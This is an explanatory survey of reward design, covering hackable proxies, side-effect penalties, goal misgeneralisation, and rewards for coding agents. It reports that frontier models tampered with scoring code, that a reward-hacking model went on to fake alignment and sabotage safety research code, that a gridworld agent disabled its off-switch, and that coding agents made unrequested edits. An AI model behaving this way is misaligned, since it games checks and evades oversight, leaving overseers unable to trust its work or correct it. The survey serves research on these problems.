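A designer who writes one reward for several environments can find that a penalty that works in one fails in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes *independent reward design*, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. An algorithm then treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward.

Suppose a delivery earns 10 points on every map, and the designer chooses hazard penalties of 0.5 for Map A, 2 for Map B and 0.5 for Map C. Each penalty works on its own map, but their average, 1.0, fails on B and C. A reward with 20 points for a delivery and a hazard penalty of 1.5 produces the right route on all three maps, so it explains the designer's choices better than any reward the designer wrote. The algorithm can find this reward because it compares the behaviour that rewards produce instead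 of their weights.

This works only if a single reward suits all the environments. Abel and colleagues proved that sometimes none does, and then the combined reward is wrong in at least one environment.

The designer also needs the right environments for testing a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes them. The program keeps a range of rewards consistent with what the designer has written so far, and looks for an environment in which following the wrong one would lead to bad results. The designer sees the result there and revises the reward.

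In simulations with a known true reward, starting from six different environments, this method recovered better rewards than choosing new environments at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. Some of the useful environments looked easy by the usual measures, so a designer who tests only on hard cases may miss them. For Booth and colleagues' participants, a program of this kind might have proposed the layout with food and water in opposite corners, where at least 11 rewards that had passed the easy test failed. But the method can search only environments that the simulator can produce, so it can't propose a flood if the simulator doesn't include floodwater.

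### Features that nobody listed

All these remedies adjust a reward using only features that someone has already chosen. Muslimani and colleagues state this as an assumption of their Lunar Lander study, where participants could change the weights on eight features but could not add a ninth. In Gran Turismo, the researchers also decided in advance which one or two weights the algorithm could learn. Inverse reward design has the same limit, though less obviously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wanted.

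Comparing runs can reveal that the reward is missing a feature. Suppose a hospital robot makes two trips of the same length and blocks the corridor equally often on both, but on one it brushes past a patient on crutches. If the reward counts only steps and blocked corridors, without discounting, both trips earn the same return whatever the weights. If a nurse prefers one trip, the reward's list of features is incomplete. The comparison can reveal this only if someone asks the nurse to compare those two trips and the recording shows the patient.

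Soft-TAC can hide this kind of evidence. During training, it stops adjusting the weights to fit disagreements that the reward cannot explain, whether they come from human error or from context that the features leave out. Its developers present this as an advantage. Human error is worth ignoring, but a disagreement caused by missing context may be the only sign of a missing requirement. A designer who learns weights this way should rewatch the pairs that the final reward still gets wrong before blaming a careless rater.

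## What training does with requirements the reward leaves out

When a reward omits a requirement the designer cares about, training usually favors agents that ignore it. Meeting most requirements takes some extra effort, if only one more step, so an agent that ignores them earns slightly more reward. If meeting a requirement doesn't affect the reward, chance determines whether the agent meets it, as with the rescue-robot policy that happened to deliver supplies in the required order.

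### Why omitted qualities get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources for something that earns reward.

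In their example, a company ranks posts for its users and cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. If no score can fall below zero, optimisation could go through these stages:

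| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the company gains, because revenue and engagement started out too low. In the last stage the reward rises by about 0.1, while diversity and well-being fall by a point each. Training would favor that 0.1 gain however far diversity and well-being fell, because the reward includes neither.

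If the missing attributes can fall far enough below zero, total value can fall below any given level, provided the person's preferences don't allow extra revenue to make up indefinitely for lost well-being. The exact condition is that, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a bounded set.

In the model, every attribute competes for the same resources and the robot optimises completely. Real conflicts are often milder, but the rescue robot's rules needed a reward of their own even though they barely interfered with its task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can end up better off by changing the reward at intervals as the state of the world changes. In the example, a company that checked diversity at the second stage and added it to the reward would have avoided most of the loss.

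### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, with the proxy that the agent trains on. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

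where $J$ is the expected return. In other words, the agent can move to a policy that earns more proxy reward and is worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. One proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, and another pays only for the attic:

| Policy | True return | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic |
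|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic proxy is hackable because the first policy earns more reward under it than the second but cleans less. The two-room proxy gives those policies equal reward, which the definition allows. It never ranks any two of the eight possible sets of rooms in the wrong order, so it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen.

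That works only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a true return of 1.9 but earns 0.9 from the two-room proxy. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy, so this proxy is now hackable too.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return of one and lowers the return of the other. They proved that pairs of reward functions are normally hackable. Expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so every reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. A set of randomised policies normally allows small changes in every direction.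 On any such set, two non-constant reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically.

The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards are Markov. It assumes nothing about how the environment behaves. It also covers sets of policies that a designer might have hoped were safe, such as all nearly optimal policies or all nearly deterministic ones. But because it assumes the true reward is Markov, it doesn't cover designers whose wishes no Markov reward can express, such as the customer who wants apples and eggs to alternate.

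For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in more than scale, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that last condition, a minor correction to the original theorem. The paper's main result matters more for robots that learn in simulation. Even with exactly the right reward, a simulator with slightly wrong physics can rank two policies in the wrong order, and on large sets of policies this is as hard to avoid as a hackable reward. Using a finite set does not guarantee a safe simulator either, even under the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy.

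A hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks a policy that solves climate change below one that washes the dishes, but this does no harm because the robot won't find the climate policy. By this definition nearly every reward in use is hackable, including those that work well. To make optimisation safe, a designer has to limit which policies the agent can reach or how hard it optimises, as well as improve the proxy.

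### Stronger agents, flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether flawed rewards do more damage as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. Some gave a requirement the wrong weight, some used a different measure for the same thing, and some measured the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored the networks by the true reward.

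With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of the five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one of these, where cars merged onto a motorway, the true aim was short journeys but the proxy rewarded average speed. Small networks merged their car and slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake, but the people in the stopped car made no progress.

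Training agents for longer, or giving them finer control or better sensors, had similar effects in the cases the researchers tried. In most of these cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the policies that exploited the difference between them. A designer therefore can't rule out reward hacking by checking that the two usually rise together.

These experiments used small networks, and not every case is convincing. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. This example is weak because a doctor might well prefer the proxy. In the Atari game, the more capable agents did better on both measures. The experiments show that added capability can turn a harmless flaw into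 a serious one, but they don't show that it usually does.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

Later work has looked for a definition that separates the harmful cases from the rest. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. The motorway case is hacking by this definition. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down once a car stops on the slip road to raise the average speed.

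The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for moving far from the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $x$ and $y$ be the improvements in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Then

$$x \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(y - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)^2}{\rho_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

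where $\rho$ is the share of time (discounted) that a policy spends on each state and action. The reasoning is that the proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. The remainder averages out over the base policy's behaviour, but a policy that behaves differently can seek out the places where it is high. The $\chi^2$ term limits how much it can collect that way.

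If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation, the true improvement is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 when $\chi^2 = 1$. When $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states the policies reach, because a small change in steering can put a car in a very different place. In their experiments, penalties that compared states led to better true reward in every environment, whereas the penalty based only on actions was sometimes hard to tune.

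If the base policy imitates careful human operators, staying close to it tends to preserve useful habits that nobody wrote into the reward. It also tends to preserve bad habits, and it limits how far the robot can improve on the operators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the proxy reward, and proves under its assumptions that optimising the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

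*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy reward can fail badly if it even slightly rewards something that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose a robot earns 100 points per delivery, and each round trip from the charger takes 50 steps. The designer adds 5 points for each step at the charger, since the robot needs a full battery to deliver. If one step of each round trip is at the charger, a working robot averages $105/50 = 2.1$ points per step, while a robot that never leaves the charger averages 5. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards progress only once.

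### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list every object a robot must not break. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that discourage disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that departure. With a suitable $\beta$, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

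The obvious choice for $d$, whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, works badly once some irreversible change is unavoidable, because the penalty is then already at its maximum. In a gridworld called Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent could later push it back. But the agent would then be on the other side of the box, so neither push is exactly reversible. Both routes get the full penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

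*Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big),$$

where $R(x; y)$ runs from 0 if $y$ can't be reached from $x$ to 1 if it can be reached easily. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, so this push now costs more.

The measure can penalize each additional broken vase less than the one before. In a room with many vases, breaking the first rules out half of all possible states, since each combination of the other vases could have occurred with this one intact or broken. Breaking the second rules out another quarter. If distance doesn't matter, the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth to the penalty. The total penalty still grows with the damage, but it gives a robot that has already broken nine vases little reason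 to spare the next.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and trains on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

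$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is large if an action greatly changes what the agent could achieve.

The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers. In tests on a version of the box problem, five random reward functions were enough for the agent to reach the goal without trapping the box. None of them referred to boxes or corners, but trapping the box limits how well the agent can do on most goals that depend on the box's position.

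The weight $\lambda$ still has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can no longer earn auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing is exactly $\lambda$. With a task reward of 1 and $\lambda = 0.67$, the net reward for finishing is 0.33. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

### The choice of baseline

Each natural choice of baseline produces its own kind of bad behaviour:

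| Baseline | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent also avoids changes that others make. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that no customer can eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work. It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to be broken. |
| The state if the agent had done nothing at this step | The penalty misses delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt costs little, because the vase is still whole at the next step. |

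Turner and colleagues use the last of these, the *stepwise inaction* baseline. In one of their tests, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step that the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the two-step delay still lets the agent disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 instead of 250, and the version of the agent that learned without a model of its environment disabled the switch.

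The fix is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps after each choice, and compare those futures. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided all the bad behaviours in the tests when the measure was combined with the stepwise baseline and these simulated futures. The researchers call avoiding these behaviours a bare minimum and don't claim to have solved the problem.

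The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to clean up. Once a robot has spilled paint, doing nothing leaves the paint on the floor, so the robot incurs no penalty for walking away. Attainable utility preservation may even penalise mopping, because it counts increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues count increases deliberately, because an agent that escapes shutdown can achieve more than one that is off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the escape. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, which lets the agent make improvements but no longer discourages it from escaping shutdown.

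*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight $\lambda$ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A designer can then choose an acceptable rate instead of a value for $\lambda$, as with the constraints in Roy and colleagues' method.

These penalties are a reasonable safeguard against broken vases, but they can't replace a behaviour specification. They measure lost options, and many requirements about how a task is done have nothing to do with options. A rescue robot that carries a parcel through a hazard zone and comes out undamaged can do everything it could do before, and so can a household robot that carries an egg past the stool, so someone still has to write rules for these cases.

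### Correct rewards and wrong goals

A policy can also go wrong when the reward leaves nothing out. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through levels generated by a program and earns reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested trained agents on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still cleared obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

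"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something the designer didn't intend. A careful designer can find reward hacking during training because it leaves a gap between reward and fitness, but with goal misgeneralisation that gap doesn't appear until the situation changes.

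The remedy is to change the training environments, because the reward was already right and rewriting it does not help. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. Similarly, if the hazard zones on a rescue robot's training maps always lie along the southern edge, a robot that keeps north will earn the full reward. The designer needs maps on which avoiding hazards and keeping north lead to different routes.

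*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour. The update changes the policy's parameters, but the finished policy need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. Whether a trained agent aims at coins, the right-hand wall or reward itself depends on what it did and learned during training.

The online essay *Reward Function Design* makes a similar point about agents that plan. These agents judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after they carry out the plan, so the estimate for an unfamiliar plan may be wrong. The essay gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but the person has learned to value other things and never takes it, so the reward never changes those values.

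However, the same essay warns that continued training tends to fit an agent's motivations more and more closely to its reward, including the reward's mistakes. On that view, an agent with enough training and ability would find the flaws in its reward. The two positions differ mostly on how far this process goes in practice, especially on whether the agent ever tries the behaviour that exploits the flaw, since reward can't reinforce behaviour the agent never tries.

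Both positions give designers a reason not to treat the reward function as a description of the agent. Designers can't infer from a correct formula that the policy learned the intended rule, or from a flawed one that the policy learned to exploit the flaw. To find out, they have to test the policy, including in situations that were absent from training.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Developers now train large language models with rewards based on checks that a program can run. For code, the reward often depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other standard methods. Passing the tests is a proxy for doing what the user asked, and a capable model may find ways to pass them without solving the problem.

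METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models of the time cheated on some of METR's test tasks. In some cases the models tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task.

In reward design, the same test score can serve as the agent's reward and as the fitness measure the designer uses to judge that reward. If the agent can cheat on the test, the designer has no independent check to reveal it. Eureka's success rate failed in a similar way when it counted a thrown package as a delivery.

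Cheating during training may also affect behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious requests and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

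The experiment did not reward sabotage. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so reinforcing cheating also strengthened the rest. This is a form of misgeneralisation, but it started from a flawed reward, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With that permission, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, presumably because permitted cheating was no longer linked to bad conduct in general.

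The experiment used tasks chosen for their weaknesses and a model that had been told about them, so it can't show how often this happens in normal training. It does suggest that a reward's effect depends on the accompanying instructions as well as the behaviour it reinforces. The permissive instruction is only a partial remedy, because the model still cheats on programming tasks and the designer still has to repair the tests.

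## Rewarding conduct in language-model agents

Developers train coding agents much as they train robots, with a task reward that a program can calculate. The agent, a language model with access to tools, reads a request, searches a code repository, edits files and runs commands. A program then runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The reward is the same if the agent also rewrote a function nobody mentioned, guessed when it should have asked, or ignored an instruction, unless this makes a test fail.

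### Rewards for passing tests

In the survey by Yang and colleagues, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The reward is usually zero until the last token. For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes the tools' output and the user's replies.

One of the two most common training algorithms, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

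$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, those two each score 1.73 and the other six each score −0.58. Training then makes every token in the passing attempts more likely, including tokens in edits unrelated to the fix. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

Tests can also accept incorrect programs or reject valid ones. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents on automatically written tests, cites work in which larger test suites exposed incorrect programs that had passed the original tests. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions.

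### Passing tests and acceptable work

METR (2026) measured how often project maintainers would accept patches written by AI models. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 of these patches without knowing which patches came from a model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues with tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem.

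The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for unneeded edits in 7,660 successful patches by 18 newer models. They undid each block of changes separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

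On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. In the average agent patch, 11% of the blocks of program code were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. Under a stricter check, which also compared each block's effect with the developer's patch, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. That check favours developers because it measures them against their own work, so it is unclear whether agents or developers make more unneeded changes.

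Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could probe, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on certain inputs. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and only 4% while debugging, so deleting debugging code at the end would remove little of it.

A designer might respond by subtracting reward for every line changed. This would discourage the agents from adding tests, which caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted in a sample of the patches. Penalizing only changes outside the request would be better, but someone has to decide what the request covers. In a clear case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), the issue asked for one new argument to a function. One agent added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. Another agent wrote 32 lines after an AI reviewer raised a hypothetical problem. This agent also removed an existing variable and added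 a new method, and its patch failed.

Agents can also act when the user only wanted an answer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a grader instructions for finding such cases. The grader first decides whether each user message is a question ("How would you add the retry logic?") or a request ("Could you add the retry logic?"). It then lists everything the agent changed after a question, such as edited files or installed software.

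Maintainers' decisions to merge or reject contributions would be a noisy reward, because an agent would often lose reward for reasons unrelated to its conduct. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected contributions from agents and found clear evidence of a fault in the agent's work in only 35.7%. Others were duplicates or had gone stale, and a third had no visible reason for rejection. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), maintainers had rejected 4% of 600 failed contributions as unwanted or excessive.

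### Training agents to ask and to follow preferences

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added rewards for asking useful questions and for asking them in the way the user prefers. The main task was to find which functions in a repository needed changing, and the second was to answer difficult research questions by searching a collection of documents.

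A language model first made the programming requests vague by cutting them from an average of 194 words to 11, keeping the general aim and at most one detail. A second language model, which could see the original request, played the user, and the agent could ask it questions. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences about questions; 12 were used in training and 8 were held back for testing.

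The reward is the sum

$$R = R_{\text{Prod}} + R_{\text{Proact}} + R_{\text{Pers}}.$$

The first term, for productivity, is the task reward. The second, for proactivity, depends on how much effort the agent's questions require from the user:

- If the original request answers every question, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05.
- A question that the user considers but can't answer costs 0.1.
- A question that would send the user off to read code or documentation costs 0.5.

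The third term, for personalisation, adds 0.05 if the agent fully follows the user's preference and otherwise subtracts a penalty. Sun and colleagues turned each preference into a short piece of code:

| The user's preference | What the code subtracts |
|---|---|
| One question at a time | 0.5 for each question that a judge model marks as breaking the rule |
| Short questions | 0.1 for each question that the judge marks as too long |
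| No questions | 1 if the agent asks anything |
| At least three questions | 1 for each turn with a question short of three |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks anything later |
| Several questions in a single turn | 1 if the agent asks in more than one turn |

The last rule does not match the preference. Its code checks that the agent doesn't ask questions in two separate turns, but not that it asks several questions, so an agent that asks only one is not penalized. Most of the other rules rely on a judge model, even "use no commas", which a program could check exactly.

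During training, Sun and colleagues clip each total reward to between 0 and 1, so the bonuses add nothing to a perfect answer, which already earns 1. An agent that gets the task completely wrong can't fall below 0, however many bad questions it asks. If the user wants no questions, asking one caps the reward at 0.05, even for a perfect answer.

The sizes of the bonuses and penalties were chosen by experiment. With neither, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81. With both, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good.

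The table shows results for finding functions from vague requests. Productivity measures how well the agent's list of functions matched the correct list. Proactivity is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user, and personalisation is the percentage in which the agent followed the user's preference. All the trained versions started from Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model.

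| Model | Productivity | Proactivity | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, without this training | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, without this training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained without the proactivity reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained without the personalisation reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

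Training on the task alone made the model much better at the task but worse at following preferences. Adding both conduct rewards lowered productivity by half a point. Averaged across both tasks and all three measures, the model trained with the full reward scored 16.7 points higher than the untrained Seed-OSS-36B and 21.6 points higher than GPT-5.

The personalisation score leaves out sessions in which the agent asked no questions. If that rule is taken literally, an agent gets no credit for obeying a user who doesn't want to be asked any.

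The eight held-back preferences included asking in Italian, writing in capitals, including a joke, and putting the question in JSON, a structured data format. The fully trained agent improved on these too. An agent trained without the personalisation reward improved at first but got worse after about 100 training steps, and its score for using JSON fell from about 1.0 to 0.3. This is good evidence that the fully trained agent learned to follow instructions about questions in general. But all eight preferences concern the wording or content of a question, so the test can't show whether the agent would obey an instruction to leave certain files alone.

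Sun and colleagues then tested the agent on the full programming task, in which it had to write the fix. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On the original, precise requests, it fell from about 56% to 53%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

In a study with real users, 33 people with programming experience worked with three agents on 100 tasks. They gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, against 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. They said it had followed their preferences in 68% of sessions, well below the 89% from simulated users on the easier task. It also asked real users more questions that took a lot of effort to answer, which had been rare in training. Some users complained of generic questions and over-engineered fixes; the reward had no term for over-engineering.

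### A sum or a gate

A designer who wants the reward to account for unrequested edits has to decide how to combine them with the rest of the reward. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix how a program reads dates and to leave all other files alone. Ten tests fail before the fix. In one attempt, the agent writes a patch that passes all ten tests but changes two other files. In another, it asks the user a question and writes a patch that passes eight tests and changes no other files.

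One possible reward is the share of tests passed, minus 0.05 for each file changed outside the request and 0.02 for each question the agent asks. Alternatively, the designer can use a *gate*, a condition that the agent has to meet to earn any reward.

| | Broad patch | Narrow patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Files changed outside the request | 2 | 0 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 1 |
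| Reward as a sum | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Reward with a gate on outside files | 0 | 0.78 |
| Reward with a gate on passing every test | 0.90 | 0 |

Summing the scores ranks the broad patch higher, but a gate on outside files reverses the order. A gate on the tests gives the narrow patch no reward, so the designer has to decide which requirement is important enough to be a gate.

A penalty of more than 0.11 per file would also make the narrow patch score higher. If the broad patch had changed only one extra file, the penalty would have to exceed 0.22. The size needed depends on the case, as with the rescue robot's hazard penalty. Under the gate, no number of passed tests makes up for a breach. A large enough penalty can also act as a gate, as in Sun and colleagues' rule for users who want no questions.

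If all eight attempts in a GRPO group change an outside file, the gate gives them all a reward of 0, and the model gets no information about which attempt was closest to obeying the rule. The designer could start with a penalty and switch to the gate once some attempts follow it.

The correct fix may also require changing a second file. The gate then gives no reward for the correct fix, much as classing hazards as a safety matter stopped the rescue robot from delivering on Map C. Unlike the robot, a language-model agent can ask the user for permission. Asking lowers the reward by 0.02, much less than two failed tests would. If the user agrees, the second file counts as part of the request, provided the program that calculates the reward takes the answer into account.

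### Rubrics and checklists

Counting changed files is easy, but many requirements need judgement. A *rubric* breaks such a judgement into separate criteria, and a language model decides whether each one holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to combine the answers. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for something undesirable, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader says the criterion holds and 0 if not:

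$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 for fixing the bug, 2 for adding a test and −3 for changing an unrelated function. A patch that fixes the bug, adds no test and changes the function earns $5/10 = 0.5$. Without that change, it would earn 0.8. A patch that does nothing earns 0.3, because it avoids the undesirable change. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, reduces this problem by giving 0 to code that fails to run and applying the rubric only to the rest.

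The criteria have to be specific enough to check. The instructions for writing criteria in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) ban vague terms such as "thoroughness" unless the criterion specifies what evidence counts. They also exclude criteria that apply equally to every attempt, since these can't separate good attempts from bad ones. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a language model write a new rubric for each programming issue. Each rubric can specify which files are relevant, what kind of edit is appropriate, and how many steps the agent should need.

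Designers can also weight topics unequally without noticing. The reward in *CODESKILL* (2026) is the share of yes-or-no questions that the agent's work satisfies, so a topic with six questions counts three times as much as one with two.

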